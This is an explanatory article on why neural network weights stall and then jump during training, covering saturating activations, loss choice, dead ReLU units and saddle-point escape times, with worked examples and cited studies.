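# Sudden changes in neural network weights during training, and whether they can be predicted

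## What it means for weights to stall and then jump

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. It takes in numbers that represent an image or a piece of text, combines them using the weights, passes the results through simple nonlinear functions and returns a prediction. Training adjusts the weights in a long series of small corrections, as many as a million for some language models, until the predictions are good.

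Although each training step makes only a small correction, a network's weights, or some group of them, may barely move for much of a training run, change a great deal within a short time, and then nearly stop again. A *plateau* is a stretch in which the loss (the measure of error) or a specified group of weights hardly changes, and a *jump* is a change that is fast compared with the plateau before it. Both occur in language models and in networks small enough to solve with pen and paper. The practical question is to what extent anyone can calculate in advance when a jump will happen.

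### Gradient descent and gradient flow

The loss is a single number for how wrong the predictions are on the training data. When the target is a quantity, a common choice is half the squared difference between target and prediction. Language models use cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct next token (a word or piece of a word). Each weight has a slope, the amount by which the loss would change per unit change of that weight, and the list of all these slopes is the gradient. Gradient descent moves every weight a little way down its slope:

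new weight = old weight − η × slope

The factor η is the learning rate, or step size. In practice, training usually uses stochastic gradient descent, which estimates the slopes from a small random batch of examples at each step.

As the steps become smaller and more numerous, the jagged path of the weights approaches a smooth curve that obeys the differential equation dw/dt = −(slope of the loss at w). This limit is called *gradient flow*. In *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, Farid (2026) compares it to a marble sliding down a landscape, so heavily damped that it has no momentum and its speed at any moment equals the steepness of the ground beneath it. Zhao stresses in *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) that gradient flow is an idealisation of small-step gradient descent, not a separate training method. It is useful because the equation can sometimes be solved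 exactly. It no longer describes training well when the steps are large relative to the curvature of the loss, and steps of that size can themselves cause sudden changes.

Under gradient flow, a weight stalls when the slope of the loss with respect to it is close to zero, and moves fast when that slope is large. This doesn't explain how the slope can stay tiny for a long time and then grow.

### The gradient as a product of factors

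The smallest useful example has one input x, one hidden unit and one output. The hidden unit multiplies x by an incoming weight w to get z = wx, then applies a nonlinear function φ to z. Multiplying the result by an outgoing weight v gives the prediction ŷ = vφ(z). The target is y, and the loss is ½(y − ŷ)².

To find the slope for w, follow a small change in w through to the loss. It changes z by x times as much. That changes the unit's output by a further factor φ′(z), the slope of the nonlinear function at its current input. The outgoing weight v carries the change to the prediction, and the prediction affects the loss in proportion to the remaining error. The chain rule of calculus multiplies these effects together, and gradient descent gives

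change in w = η × (y − ŷ) × v × φ′(z) × x

The factors after the learning rate are the output error, the outgoing weight, the activation derivative and the input. *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018) starts from the same rule for a network of linear units, where the activation derivative is always 1 and drops out. With cross-entropy loss, the output error is the difference between the target and the predicted probabilities, and the rest of the formula has the same form. A deeper network adds more outgoing weights and activation derivatives to the chain of factors.

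A product is small when one of its factors is small. If every factor is 1 and η = 0.1, the weight w moves by 0.1 in a step. If the outgoing weight v is 0.001 and the other factors stay at 1, w moves by only 0.0001. An error ten times as large would raise that to just 0.001. So w plateaus whenever any factor is near zero, and we can't tell which factor is responsible from a flat stretch of the curve alone.

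The formula holds for one example, but training averages over many, and the average can vanish when examples push in opposite directions, even if no single factor is small. Many networks also train with Adam, an optimiser that rescales each weight's step using the recent sizes of its gradients, which partly cancels a factor that is uniformly small. Even so, in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, Gopalani and Hu (2025) found long plateaus in small transformers trained with Adam and with plain stochastic gradient descent.

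A small factor alone gives only a slow crawl. For a jump, some factor has to grow as the weight moves. The outgoing weight is a natural candidate because training changes it too, at a rate proportional to the hidden unit's output, which in turn grows with w. Saxe and colleagues reduce this mutual help to two equations. Let c and d be the strengths of one pattern in the first and second layers, s the strength the network should reach, and τ a constant that sets the time scale. Then

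τ dc/dt = d(s − cd)  and  τ dd/dt = c(s − cd)

Each strength multiplies the other's speed. If s = 1, τ = 1 and both strengths start at 0.01, their initial speed is only about 0.01 because the outgoing weight is small. Their speed rises to 0.375 by the time both reach 0.5, then falls to 0.02 at 0.99 because the error s − cd is almost zero. The same pair of equations therefore produces the plateau, the jump and the second stall.

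A network with a single layer of weights has no initial plateau. Its strength b follows τ db/dt = s − b, so b changes fastest at the first step and slows as it approaches s.

### Softmax attention

Language models of the transformer type contain another place where factors can grow. In an attention layer, the model computes a score for each token in the context, saying how relevant that token is to the current position. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one:

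attention weight of token i = exp(score of i) / sum of exp(score) over all tokens

The layer then averages the tokens' vectors using these weights. Three tokens with equal scores each get a weight of one third. If one score rises by 2, that token's weight becomes 0.79 and the other two get about 0.11 each.

Attention weights are recalculated for every input from scores, and training adjusts the matrices that produce those scores. The product rule still applies to these matrices. In the one-layer transformer that Tian, Wang and colleagues (2023) analyse in *Scan and Snap*, the update to the scores contains the output error, the weights of the layer above and the current attention weights. A token that receives little attention therefore contributes little gradient, and more attention to a token can make that attention grow faster.

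### Two meanings of "snap"

In everyday use, "snap" means to give way suddenly after apparent calm. Farid uses the word this way for a loaded structure that snaps through to a buckled state, and people usually mean the same thing when they say a network's weights "snapped into place."

The "snap" that Tian and colleagues describe is a slowdown, although their paper's title could suggest a sudden leap. It is close to the opposite of a stall followed by a jump. In their account, attention first "scans", moving from a uniform spread towards tokens that are distinctive for a particular next token. It then slows, and the combination of tokens stays almost fixed. The weights keep changing, but only logarithmically with time, so they look motionless on a plot even though the gradient is not zero.

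From here on, *jump* means the fast change after a plateau, and *freeze* means a slowdown so strong that the weights look fixed. *Snap* also means a freeze, but is used only when discussing the work of Tian and colleagues.

Other terms for sudden changes are no more precise. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2023) uses "breakthrough", "phase transition", "break" and "emergence" interchangeably, while Gopalani and Hu write of "abrupt learning". None of these terms specifies how fast a change must be to qualify.

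### How to judge whether a change is abrupt

Suppose a weight starts at 0.001 and doubles every 100 steps. It reaches 0.032 after 500 steps, 0.256 after 800, and just over 1 after 1,000. On a plot running from 0 to 1, the curve stays near 0 for most of the run and then rises steeply, with half of the total growth in the last 100 steps. Yet the weight grows by about 0.7 percent at every step, and there is no particular step at which the curve takes off. If the first 500 steps are plotted on a vertical axis that ends at 0.032, the take-off seems to come much earlier. The two-layer equations above behave this way while c and d are small, since each then grows in proportion to its own size.

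A change can look sudden without being discontinuous, so "abrupt" has to mean fast compared with the wait before it. If the same weight starts at 0.000001, it needs about 2,000 steps to reach 1, twice as many as before, but the last half of the growth still takes 100 steps.

Saxe and colleagues build their criterion on this comparison. They divide the duration of the transition by the total learning time, where the transition begins when the learned strength is a small distance ε above zero and ends when it is ε below its final value. As the starting strength shrinks towards zero, the ratio tends to 0 for the two-layer network and to about 1 for the single-layer one. This separates the two networks clearly in the limit, but the two-layer ratio falls slowly. With a final strength of 1 and ε = 0.01, their formulas give a ratio of 0.67 for a starting strength of 0.0001, and still 0.40 for a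 starting strength of 0.00000001. The ratio also depends on ε, so it means little unless ε is reported with it. Raising ε to 0.1 lowers the ratio for a starting strength of 0.0001 from 0.67 to 0.39.

Miller, Gleeson and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Sharpness in Grokking*, measure the slope of the jump directly. They study grokking, in which a network does well on new data long after it has fitted its training data. They fit a standard S-shaped curve to accuracy over training and record the time of its midpoint and the steepness there. They report the steepness of the late jump both on its own and divided by the steepness of the earlier jump in training accuracy, which removes the overall pace of learning. In a linear model and in a small network trained on a parity task, the late jump was less steep by both measures when the relative delay was longer. This does not contradict the criterion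 of Saxe and colleagues, because neither measure takes the length of the wait into account. A change that lasts 1,000 steps after a plateau of 100,000 has a lower slope than one that lasts 100 steps after a plateau of 200, but it takes up a far smaller share of the run, so it is the more abrupt of the two if abruptness means surprise rather than speed.

#### The time axis

Researchers often plot training on a logarithmic axis, where the distance from step 100 to step 1,000 equals the distance from step 1,000 to step 10,000. This can make learning appear to jump when it doesn't. The single-layer network, which has no plateau, completes 1 percent of its learning by time 0.01τ, 10 percent by 0.1τ, 63 percent by τ and practically all of it by 10τ. Those four times are equally spaced on a logarithmic axis, so the curve looks flat, then steep, then flat again.

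For this reason, Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, looked for a transition on a linear axis. They trained a model with 3.6 million parameters to predict Shakespeare one character at a time. As the model began to produce coherent words, its vocabulary statistics shifted distinctly, but the loss curve showed no corresponding change. The experiment shows that a transition can appear without a logarithmic axis. However, it covers only one small model and measures the words the model generated rather than its weights.

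Training steps may be a misleading scale for measuring jumps, since an optimiser can move the weights further in some steps than in others. Chen and colleagues checked this in BERT, a language model that learns to fill in hidden words, by replotting its training against the overall size of the weights, their distance from the starting point and the approximate length of the path they had travelled. The jumps remained in all three plots. If they had occurred only because the weights moved further per step, plotting against path length should have smoothed them out. The model's behaviour must therefore have changed unusually fast relative to the distance the weights travelled.

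#### The spacing of checkpoints

Most training runs save the weights only at intervals, as checkpoints, so no analysis can show how a change unfolded if it took less time than the gap between two checkpoints. If the gap is 1,000 steps, a change that takes 300 steps and one that takes 900 can both appear as a single jump from one checkpoint to the next.

Chen and colleagues had this problem with a public set of BERT training runs. The saved checkpoints broadly agreed with their own results but were too far apart to show when syntactic attention suddenly rose. Their method for locating a jump also depends on a chosen interval, Δ. It compares the change over the next Δ steps with the change over the previous Δ steps and picks the point where the difference is greatest. This rule always returns some point. For the doubling weight above, it picks the last step it can evaluate, although nothing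 special happens there. The method is therefore better suited to dating a jump that other evidence has established than to showing that one occurred.

*Mode Dynamics* (2026) measures the effect of checkpoint spacing by extracting the leading directions of weight change from a run's checkpoints, then repeating the extraction with some checkpoints left out. On a scale where 1 means identical, the five leading directions overlapped with those from 100-step spacing by 0.850 at 200 steps, 0.743 at 500 and 0.527 at 1,000. Sparse checkpoints therefore alter the directions in weight space along which a change appears to happen, as well as blurring its timing.

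#### The quantity on the vertical axis

Whether a training run appears to stall and then jump can depend on which quantity is measured. Gopalani and Hu trained a one-layer transformer to add neighbouring numbers in a sequence, and tracked the share of its attention that fell on the positions the finished solution uses. The loss barely decreased between steps 50 and 150, then dropped suddenly. The attention share rose noticeably over the same 100 steps, so the network was already moving toward the solution while the loss was nearly flat. Across the whole run, the attention share climbed from near 0 to near 0.8, more gradually than the loss fell.

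## How the activation derivative stops a weight or speeds it up

The activation derivative is the easiest factor of the gradient to study alone, because one unit trained on one example is enough to show its effect.

### One sigmoid unit worked in full

The sigmoid function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any input z into an output between 0 and 1. An input of −5 gives 0.0067, an input of 0 gives 0.5, and an input of 5 gives 0.9933. If σ stands for the output, the slope is σ(1 − σ), which peaks at 0.25 when z = 0 and falls towards zero on both sides. A unit is *saturated* when its input is so far from 0 that the slope is close to zero.

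Suppose the unit has a single weight and a fixed input of 1, so that z is simply the weight, and suppose its output is the network's prediction. The target is 1 and the loss is ½(1 − σ)². Only two factors of the gradient then vary, the output error 1 − σ and the activation derivative σ(1 − σ). Under gradient flow,

dz/dt = (1 − σ) × σ(1 − σ) = σ(1 − σ)²

At z = −5 the error is 0.993, close to its maximum of 1, but the derivative is only 0.0066, so z moves at a speed of 0.0066. The speed rises to a maximum of 0.148 when the output reaches one third, and then falls. At an output of 0.99, the error and the derivative are both about 0.01, and the speed is 0.0001.

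The equation has an exact solution. Since σ = e^z/(1 + e^z) and 1 − σ = 1/(1 + e^z), the time needed per unit of z is (1 + e^z)³/e^z, which multiplies out to e^(−z) + 3 + 3e^z + e^(2z). Integrating term by term gives

t = 3z + 3e^z + ½e^(2z) − e^(−z) + constant

Starting from z = −5, the output takes 148 time units to rise from 0.007 to 0.1, another 18 to reach 0.5, another 71 to reach 0.9, and about another 5,140 to reach 0.99. With a learning rate of 0.1, a time unit is about ten training steps. This one equation therefore produces a plateau, a jump and a freeze. The term e^(−z) accounts for most of the plateau, and ½e^(2z) for most of the freeze.

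This plateau ends more abruptly than it would under exponential growth, because the output's doubling time shrinks. The output takes 52 time units to go from 0.01 to 0.02, then 27 to reach 0.04 and 15 to reach 0.08. A larger output means a larger derivative, which moves the weight faster, so while the output is small, it grows at a rate of roughly σ².

The length of the plateau depends on where the weight starts. Starting from z = −10, the output takes about 22,000 time units to reach 0.1, roughly 150 times as long as from z = −5, but the climb from 0.1 to 0.9 still takes 89 time units. For a deeply saturated start, the wait is close to e^(−z), so anyone who knows the starting weight can calculate when the jump will come. An error of 0.1 in the starting weight shifts the predicted time by about 10 percent.

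Near 1, the remaining error shrinks in proportion to 1/√(2t). Cutting it to a tenth takes a hundred times as long, and going from 0.99 to 0.999 would take almost 500,000 time units.

### How cross-entropy cancels the derivative

For a target of 1, the cross-entropy loss is −log σ. Its slope with respect to the output is −1/σ, which becomes enormous when the output is close to the wrong end. Multiplying by the sigmoid's own slope, σ(1 − σ), leaves −(1 − σ), so

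dz/dt = 1 − σ

The activation derivative cancels because the loss becomes steeper at exactly the rate at which the sigmoid becomes flatter, leaving only the output error. At z = −5, the weight now moves at a rate of 0.993, about 150 times as fast as with squared error.

The solution is t = z + e^z + constant. The output takes 2.9 time units to go from 0.007 to 0.1, 3.1 more to reach 0.5, another 10 to reach 0.9 and 92 more to reach 0.99. There is no initial plateau, because z moves fastest at the start and only slows from there. Learning still slows down at the end because the error goes to zero, but the slowdown is milder, with the remaining error shrinking in proportion to 1/t.

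The same cancellation happens when a softmax output feeds into cross-entropy, the usual arrangement in language models. With very large weights, the weight updates then vanish only if the network is confidently right. If it is confidently wrong, the output error stays near its maximum and passes through the softmax undiminished. *Random Feedback Alignment Algorithms to train Neural Networks* (Chu and Bacho, 2023) uses cross-entropy, but concludes that very large weights make the updates vanish in any network with a softmax output, because the derivative of softmax vanishes.

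The cancellation happens only at the output layer. Hidden units and the softmax inside attention keep their activation derivatives. The choice of loss can still affect the whole network, however. In *Understanding the difficulty of training deep feedforward neural networks*, Glorot and Bengio (2010) plotted both losses against two weights of a small network, one from each layer, using random inputs and targets. The flat regions were clearly more severe with squared error.

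### Early remedies for flat spots

Squared error was the usual loss when backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients layer by layer, came into wide use in the 1980s, so researchers encountered the saturated sigmoid early and tried to fix it directly. In 1988 Scott Fahlman of Carnegie Mellon University proposed adding a constant to the sigmoid's derivative. The constant is 0.1 in his public code for Quickprop, a faster variant of backpropagation, and a comment there gives its purpose as eliminating "the flat spots". The code also replaces the output error with a function that grows steeply as the error nears 1. At z = −5 in the example above, this would raise the error signal from 0.99 to 5.7.

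Adding 0.1 to the derivative, and changing nothing else, shortens the plateau in the worked example from 148 time units to 22.

| Rise in output | Squared error | Squared error, 0.1 added to the derivative | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.007 to 0.1 | 148 | 22 | 2.9 |
| 0.1 to 0.5 | 18 | 11 | 3.1 |
| 0.5 to 0.9 | 71 | 41 | 10 |
| 0.9 to 0.99 | 5,140 | 750 | 92 |

Raising the derivative, however, means that the weights no longer follow the true gradient of the loss. Soon afterwards, Haffner, Waibel and Shikano tried the same change in *Fast Back-Propagation Learning Methods for Neural Networks in Speech*, on networks that recognised the consonants B, D and G. It helped when convergence was slow. On larger training sets, faster learning went with worse results on new data, particularly with the raised derivative, and the researchers linked this to weights and weight changes that had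 become too large.

In *Evolving Efficient Learning Algorithms for Binary Mappings*, Bullinaria later used simulated evolution to choose the settings and find out which remedy was best. Each population held 100 small networks, which inherited their learning rates, starting weight ranges and offsets from two parents, with random mutations. The networks had to learn one of two tasks with binary targets, either simple pattern recognition or a mapping with mostly regular and some irregular cases. Those with the fewest wrong outputs were most likely to survive and breed.

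With squared error and no offset, even the evolved networks could not master either task. After about 60 passes through the training data, about 96 percent of the remaining output errors on the pattern task were larger than 0.99, and 92 percent on the other. Nearly all the wrong outputs were saturated at the wrong end rather than near 0.5. Bullinaria's explanation is that the most frequent or regular examples dominate the early weight changes and push the outputs for other examples into error, where they are stuck by the time the network has learned the dominant examples.

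Networks evolved with cross-entropy learned both tasks. Bullinaria also selected for fast learning under squared error, letting evolution add an offset to the output derivative. On the pattern task, the offset rose to about 50, far above the customary 0.1, and was still rising when the simulation ended. The sigmoid's derivative never exceeds 0.25, so an offset of 50 in effect removes the derivative from the formula and makes the update nearly proportional to the output error. That is the cross-entropy update with a larger learning rate, and the evolved learning rates had shrunk to compensate.

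### Hidden layers that saturate and later recover

Cross-entropy can't do the same for hidden layers, where Glorot and Bengio found a long plateau. They trained networks with up to five hidden layers of 1,000 units each to identify the shapes in small artificial images, using cross-entropy loss throughout. To watch for saturation, they recorded the units' outputs on a fixed set of 300 test images during training.

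In a network with four hidden layers of sigmoid units, the outputs of the last hidden layer dropped close to 0 very early in training, stayed there until around epoch 100, and then slowly rose. As they rose, the first hidden layer began to saturate and settle. In a network with five hidden layers, the last hidden layer's outputs never rose back during training.

Glorot and Bengio suggest a reason for both the fall and the recovery. At the start, the lower layers have random weights, so their outputs are of little use for telling shapes apart. The output layer can reduce the loss faster through its biases, which are constants added to its inputs regardless of the image. Gradient descent therefore suppresses the last hidden layer's contribution by pushing its outputs towards 0. A sigmoid is saturated when its output is near 0, so hardly any gradient reaches the layers below. The little that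 gets through slowly makes the lower layers more useful, and eventually the gradient pulls the last hidden layer out of saturation.

This remains a hypothesis, though one observation supports it. Sigmoid networks didn't saturate in this way when their starting weights came from unsupervised pretraining, which gives the lower layers useful features.

The product rule explains why a unit in this state is hard to move. Its incoming weights stall because the activation derivative is near zero, and its outgoing weights stall because their gradient is multiplied by the unit's own output, which is also near zero. Depth can shrink gradients even without saturation. The gradient of a weight in the first of five sigmoid layers contains five activation derivatives, each at most 0.25, so their product is at most about 0.001. Only large weights in later layers could offset this.

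The four-layer sigmoid network recovered from saturation but still reached a poorer solution than networks with activation functions that are symmetric around zero, and it also did worse on new images.

### Tails, dead units and smooth alternatives

How long a saturated unit waits depends on how fast the slope of its activation function dies away. The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, has the same S shape as the sigmoid but runs from −1 to 1. Softsign, defined as z/(1 + |z|), has the same range and approaches its limits much more slowly. ReLU outputs z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. GELU, common in transformers, multiplies z by the probability that a standard normal variable is smaller than z, which gives a smooth curve close to ReLU. Their derivatives at five inputs are:

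| Function | z = −5 | z = −2 | z = 0 | z = 2 | z = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid | 0.0066 | 0.105 | 0.25 | 0.105 | 0.0066 |
| Tanh | 0.0002 | 0.071 | 1 | 0.071 | 0.0002 |
| Softsign | 0.028 | 0.111 | 1 | 0.111 | 0.028 |
| ReLU | 0 | 0 | undefined | 1 | 1 |
| GELU | −0.000007 | −0.085 | 0.5 | 1.085 | 1.000 |

Tanh has a larger slope than the sigmoid in the middle and a much smaller one in the tails, where each further unit of z divides the sigmoid's slope by about 2.7 and tanh's by about 7.4. Unlike the sigmoid, tanh has an output of 0 in the middle of its range, where its slope is 1, so suppressing a layer doesn't saturate it. In Glorot and Bengio's experiments, tanh networks instead saturated one layer at a time, starting with the first hidden layer and moving up, and the two researchers had no explanation for this. With softsign, the layers moved together and saturated less. Many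 softsign units finished with outputs between 0.6 and 0.8 in absolute value, where the slope is between 0.16 and 0.04. These slopes are small, but many times larger than the slope of a tanh unit close to its limit.

#### Dead ReLU units

While a ReLU unit is active, its derivative is 1 however large its weights become, so it doesn't saturate for large positive inputs. For negative inputs the derivative is exactly 0. If z is negative for every training example, the unit is *dead*. Its incoming weights get no gradient, and neither do its outgoing weights, because its output is always 0. Gradient descent doesn't change these weights at all, whereas it still slowly changes those of a sigmoid unit at z = −10, which will eventually leave saturation.

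Such a unit can become active again only if something other than its own gradient changes its input. Suppose it computes z = a − b, where a and b are the outputs of two units in the layer below. With a = 0.2 and b = 0.5, z is −0.3 and the unit is inactive. The units below also feed other units, and gradients through those units may raise a to 0.6. Then z becomes 0.1 and the derivative switches from 0 to 1. The weights still change continuously, but their speed can go from zero to its full value in a single step. Nobody could predict the timing of this jump from the unit's own weights, because they don't move until it happens.

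A dead unit in the first hidden layer takes its inputs directly from the data, so on a fixed training set plain gradient descent never revives it. Some additions to gradient descent can still change its weights, such as weight decay, which shrinks them a little at every step regardless of the gradient. If the unit has a positive bias that isn't shrunk, its negative weights may eventually get close enough to zero for z to become positive.

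#### GELU and similar functions

GELU replaces the sharp corner of ReLU with a curve, so its derivative is almost never exactly zero. The derivative crosses zero at about z = −0.75 and is negative below that point. The function reaches its minimum there, slightly below 0, and returns towards 0 as z becomes more negative.

The dip can make a GELU unit stall almost as completely as a dead ReLU unit. Suppose a GELU unit with a positive outgoing weight is at z = −2 on an example where a larger output would reduce the loss. The derivative there is −0.085, so gradient descent raises the output by making z more negative. The unit then drifts into the tail, where the derivative is only a few millionths in size at z = −5. SiLU, a related function that multiplies z by σ(z), has a thicker tail, with a derivative of about −0.027 at z = −5.

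### When activation patterns settle

The *activation pattern* of a ReLU network for a given input is the list of which units are on and which are off. It fixes every activation derivative, since the derivative is 1 for a unit that is on and 0 for one that is off. While the pattern for an input stays the same, the network's output for that input comes from multiplying weight matrices and adding biases, with no nonlinearity left. Any stall or jump on that input must then come from the other factors of the gradient.

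In *Regime Change Hypothesis*, Pérez-Corral, Fernández-Hernández and colleagues (2026) measured whether patterns settle before weights do. They first proved that, for almost every choice of weights and almost every input, a small enough change to the weights leaves the pattern unchanged. This is because, if no unit's input is exactly zero, a small enough change can't flip the sign of any of them. The proof doesn't cover how much patterns change over a whole training run, so the evidence for the hypothesis comes from the experiments.

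The experiments covered 18 combinations of network and dataset, from small classifiers for tables of data to image networks and transformers. After every batch, the researchers recorded how far the average weight had moved. They also recorded changes in activation patterns, measured as the fraction of units that had switched on or off on a fixed set of validation examples. They smoothed both curves, rescaled each to run from about 0 to 1, and took its average height over the run. A low average means that most of the change happened in a small part of the run. The average for weights divided by the average for patterns is above 1 when pattern changes die away sooner.

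The ratio was above 1 in 17 of the 18 cases, with a mean of 3.85. The exception, at 0.71, was a small fully connected network trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Pérez-Corral and colleagues attribute the low ratio to large swings in the activation patterns during the first batches. The dataset alone can't explain it, because LeNet5, a small convolutional network, had a ratio of 3.15 on the same digits.

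The values vary widely around the mean. The median is about 2.7, and five of the 17 positive cases lie between 1.05 and 1.3, which is hardly a difference. Four transformers raise the mean. GPT-2 on Wikipedia text is at 12, and three image models are at 7.2, 9.9 and 11. For GPT-2, the average height was 0.97 for weight changes and 0.08 for pattern changes. The pattern changes slowed quickly, while the weights kept changing at almost their top speed until the end.

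Part of that contrast may come from the optimiser. All the transformers used AdamW, so the results can't separate its effect from that of the architecture. AdamW is a version of Adam, whose rescaling can keep steps large as gradients shrink, and the runs had no schedule that lowered the learning rate. The nine cases with AdamW have a mean ratio of 5.9, against 1.8 for the nine with plain Adam or stochastic gradient descent.

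A ratio of 3 means that the rescaled curve for patterns was on average a third as high. The researchers point out that this is not a ratio of settling times, although their abstract says pattern changes decay three times earlier. The result applies only to ReLU. The researchers replaced the transformers' usual activation functions with ReLU to get a clear distinction between on and off, and they leave open whether GELU or SiLU networks behave the same way.

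### Plateaus without saturation

Saturation can't explain all plateaus, because networks with no saturated units have them too. The two-layer linear network of Saxe and colleagues is the clearest example.

The same thing happens in nonlinear networks. In *Loss Landscape of Shallow ReLU-like Neural Networks*, Wu, Şimşek and Ged (2025) analyse networks with one hidden layer whose activation function has one constant slope for positive inputs and a different one for negative inputs. If the slopes are 1 and 0.1, for example, no unit can saturate or die. When training starts from very small weights, the loss still typically stays nearly constant for stretches, with steep drops in between. Their gradient formulas show that the cause is the same as in the linear network. Incoming and outgoing weights determine how fast each other change, so both barely move when both are tiny. The weights are then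 close to a saddle point, where the gradient is zero but the loss still falls in some direction.

Other plateaus come from gradients that cancel across examples. Maleknia and Sato (2026), in *Plateaus, Optima, and Overfitting in Multi-Layer Perceptrons*, study a network of two tanh units with the output v₁ tanh(w₁x) + v₂ tanh(w₂x). If the two units have the same weights, they receive the same gradient at every step and stay identical, so together they can do no more than a single unit could. Once they reach the best fit available to one unit, the gradients from different examples cancel. Units that are nearly identical can separate, but slowly at first. The weights may be moderate throughout, so the derivative of tanh need not be small. It is at least 0.42 for inputs z between −1 and 1.

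Changing the loss or activation function does not reliably fix plateaus of this kind. Recording the activation derivatives during a plateau is a simple way to check whether saturation could be responsible. If most of them are near zero across the training data, saturation is a plausible cause. If not, the plateau must come from small weights elsewhere in the chain, a small output error, or gradients that cancel across examples.

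## Plateaus near saddle points and the time needed to leave them

Small weights in two layers can cause a plateau even when no unit is saturated, because each layer's weights multiply the other layer's gradient. For a linear network with one weight per layer, the equations that describe training can be solved exactly to find the length of the plateau.

### One weight in each layer

In the earlier equations for c and d, set τ = 1 and write u for the incoming weight, v for the outgoing weight and λ for the target. The prediction is s = uv, and the equations become

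du/dt = v(λ − s)  and  dv/dt = u(λ − s)

By the product rule of calculus, s changes at the rate (u² + v²)(λ − s). If the two weights are equal, u² + v² is 2s, and

ds/dt = 2s(λ − s)

While s is small, it grows exponentially at a rate of about 2λ. Starting from s₀,

s(t) = λ / (1 + ((λ − s₀)/s₀) × e^(−2λt))

and s reaches half of λ at

t = (1/2λ) × ln((λ − s₀)/s₀)

For λ = 1 and a starting strength of 10⁻⁴ (two weights of 0.01), the strength reaches half its target at time 4.6. For a starting strength of 10⁻⁸, it does so at time 9.2. The rise from 10 to 90 percent of the target takes 2.2 time units in both cases, so a smaller start delays the jump without changing its shape.

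This wait is much easier to calculate reliably than the wait for a saturated sigmoid, which grows exponentially with the starting weight's distance from zero. Here the wait varies only with the logarithm of the starting strength s₀, so doubling s₀ brings the jump forward by 0.35 time units when λ = 1. An error in λ matters more, because the wait is inversely proportional to λ.

The point u = v = 0 is a saddle point. Close to it, the loss is approximately ½λ² − λuv, which falls if the two weights grow with the same sign and rises if they grow with opposite signs. Weights of 0.01 and −0.01 therefore shrink towards zero together and never escape. Weights of 0.01 and −0.0099 do escape, but only after their difference has shrunk and their sum, initially 0.0001, has grown. They reach the half-way point after about 9.9 time units instead of 4.6. The time needed to escape therefore depends on how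 far the starting point lies along the escape direction, u = v, and not just on the size of the weights.

One small weight isn't enough for a plateau either. Gradient flow keeps u² − v² constant, so if one weight starts much larger than the other, a large difference persists. If u = 1 and v = 0.0001, the starting strength is again 10⁻⁴, but s gets halfway in 0.6 time units because v moves at nearly full speed from the start.

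### Several modes and the staircase

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, obtained this solution for linear networks with a whole layer of hidden units. They used singular value decomposition to split the matrix of correlations between inputs and target outputs into *modes*. Each mode pairs an input pattern with an output pattern, and its singular value measures its strength. If the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance, and the starting weights already line up with these patterns, each mode follows the equation above independently, with its singular value as λ. The network learns strong modes first because the wait is inversely proportional to λ.

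With a second mode of strength 0.5 alongside the first, the total loss starts at 0.625, falls to about 0.125 when the network has learned the first mode, and then falls to 0. Whether a visible step separates the two drops depends on the starting strength:

| Starting strength of both modes | First mode rises from 10 to 90% | Second mode rises from 10 to 90% | Gap between the two rises |
|---|---|---|---|
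| 10⁻² | 1.2 to 3.4 | 1.7 to 6.1 | none, they overlap |
| 10⁻⁴ | 3.5 to 5.7 | 6.3 to 10.7 | 0.6 |
| 10⁻⁸ | 8.1 to 10.3 | 15.5 to 19.9 | 5.2 |

The staircase is therefore a feature of small starting weights. The same two modes produce one drawn-out descent if training starts at 10⁻².

In practice, starting weights are random and don't line up with the modes, so different modes compete for the same hidden units. To see how much this matters, Saxe and colleagues trained a linear network from small random weights on 32 input patterns, each associated with 1,000 features generated by a branching tree. The formula approximated the simulated curves reasonably well, with some delay. It also approximated the curves of a network with tanh units on the same task, although Saxe and colleagues warn that this agreement probably depends on the problem.

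### More than two small layers

With more layers the wait grows much faster. For a chain of n equal weights, the equation that Saxe and colleagues derive for deep linear networks becomes

ds/dt = n × s^(2 − 2/n) × (λ − s)

For n = 2 this is the equation above. For n = 3, the growth rate of s is itself close to zero while s is small, so growth is slower than exponential at first and speeds up later. With λ = 1, the equation gives these times:

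| Number of small weights in the chain | Half-way time, all starting at 0.01 | Half-way time, all starting at 0.001 | Rise from 10 to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.68 | 0.69 | 2.2 |
| 2 | 4.6 | 6.9 | 2.2 |
| 3 | 99 | 999 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 5,000 | 500,000 | 1.8 |

The jump takes about 2 time units in every row, but with four weights the plateau before it may last thousands of times as long. The time of the jump also becomes harder to predict with more weights. An error of 10 percent in the starting size of the small weights shifts that time by about 10 percent when there are three and about 20 percent when there are four.

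Rawal and DeWeese (2026), in *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*, prove that when only some layers start with small weights, the number of those layers determines how the escape time scales, and the total depth affects only constant factors. In their networks, the weights in the first r layers start at a small size ε and the rest start at size 1. As ε shrinks, the time to leave the first saddle stays roughly constant if r = 1, grows like ln(1/ε) if r = 2, and grows like 1/ε^(r−2) if r is 3 or more. These scalings match the rows of the table.

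Their result holds for nonlinear networks, because a smooth activation function is almost a straight line for inputs near zero. It covers tanh, GELU and SiLU, but not ReLU, which has a corner at zero, or the sigmoid, whose output at zero is 0.5. The theorem also assumes gradient flow, squared error and a single output.

Here Γ takes the place of λ. Γ is the length of the vector obtained by averaging target times input over the data. It can be computed from a dataset before training, and the escape time is inversely proportional to it. The theorem does not give an escape time if Γ is zero, for example when the target is x² and the inputs are symmetric around zero.

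Only this one vector matters at first. Rawal and DeWeese show that when a target is made of several features, the network therefore picks them all up together at the first escape, in proportions fixed in advance, rather than in a staircase. This is consistent with the linear case, where a correlation matrix with one output has only one mode.

When three or more layers have small weights, measuring the curvature of the loss doesn't reveal which directions lead away from the saddle point. For a product of three weights, every second derivative of the loss is zero at the origin. The loss still falls in some directions, but only in proportion to the cube of the distance from the origin.

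### Smaller networks inside larger ones

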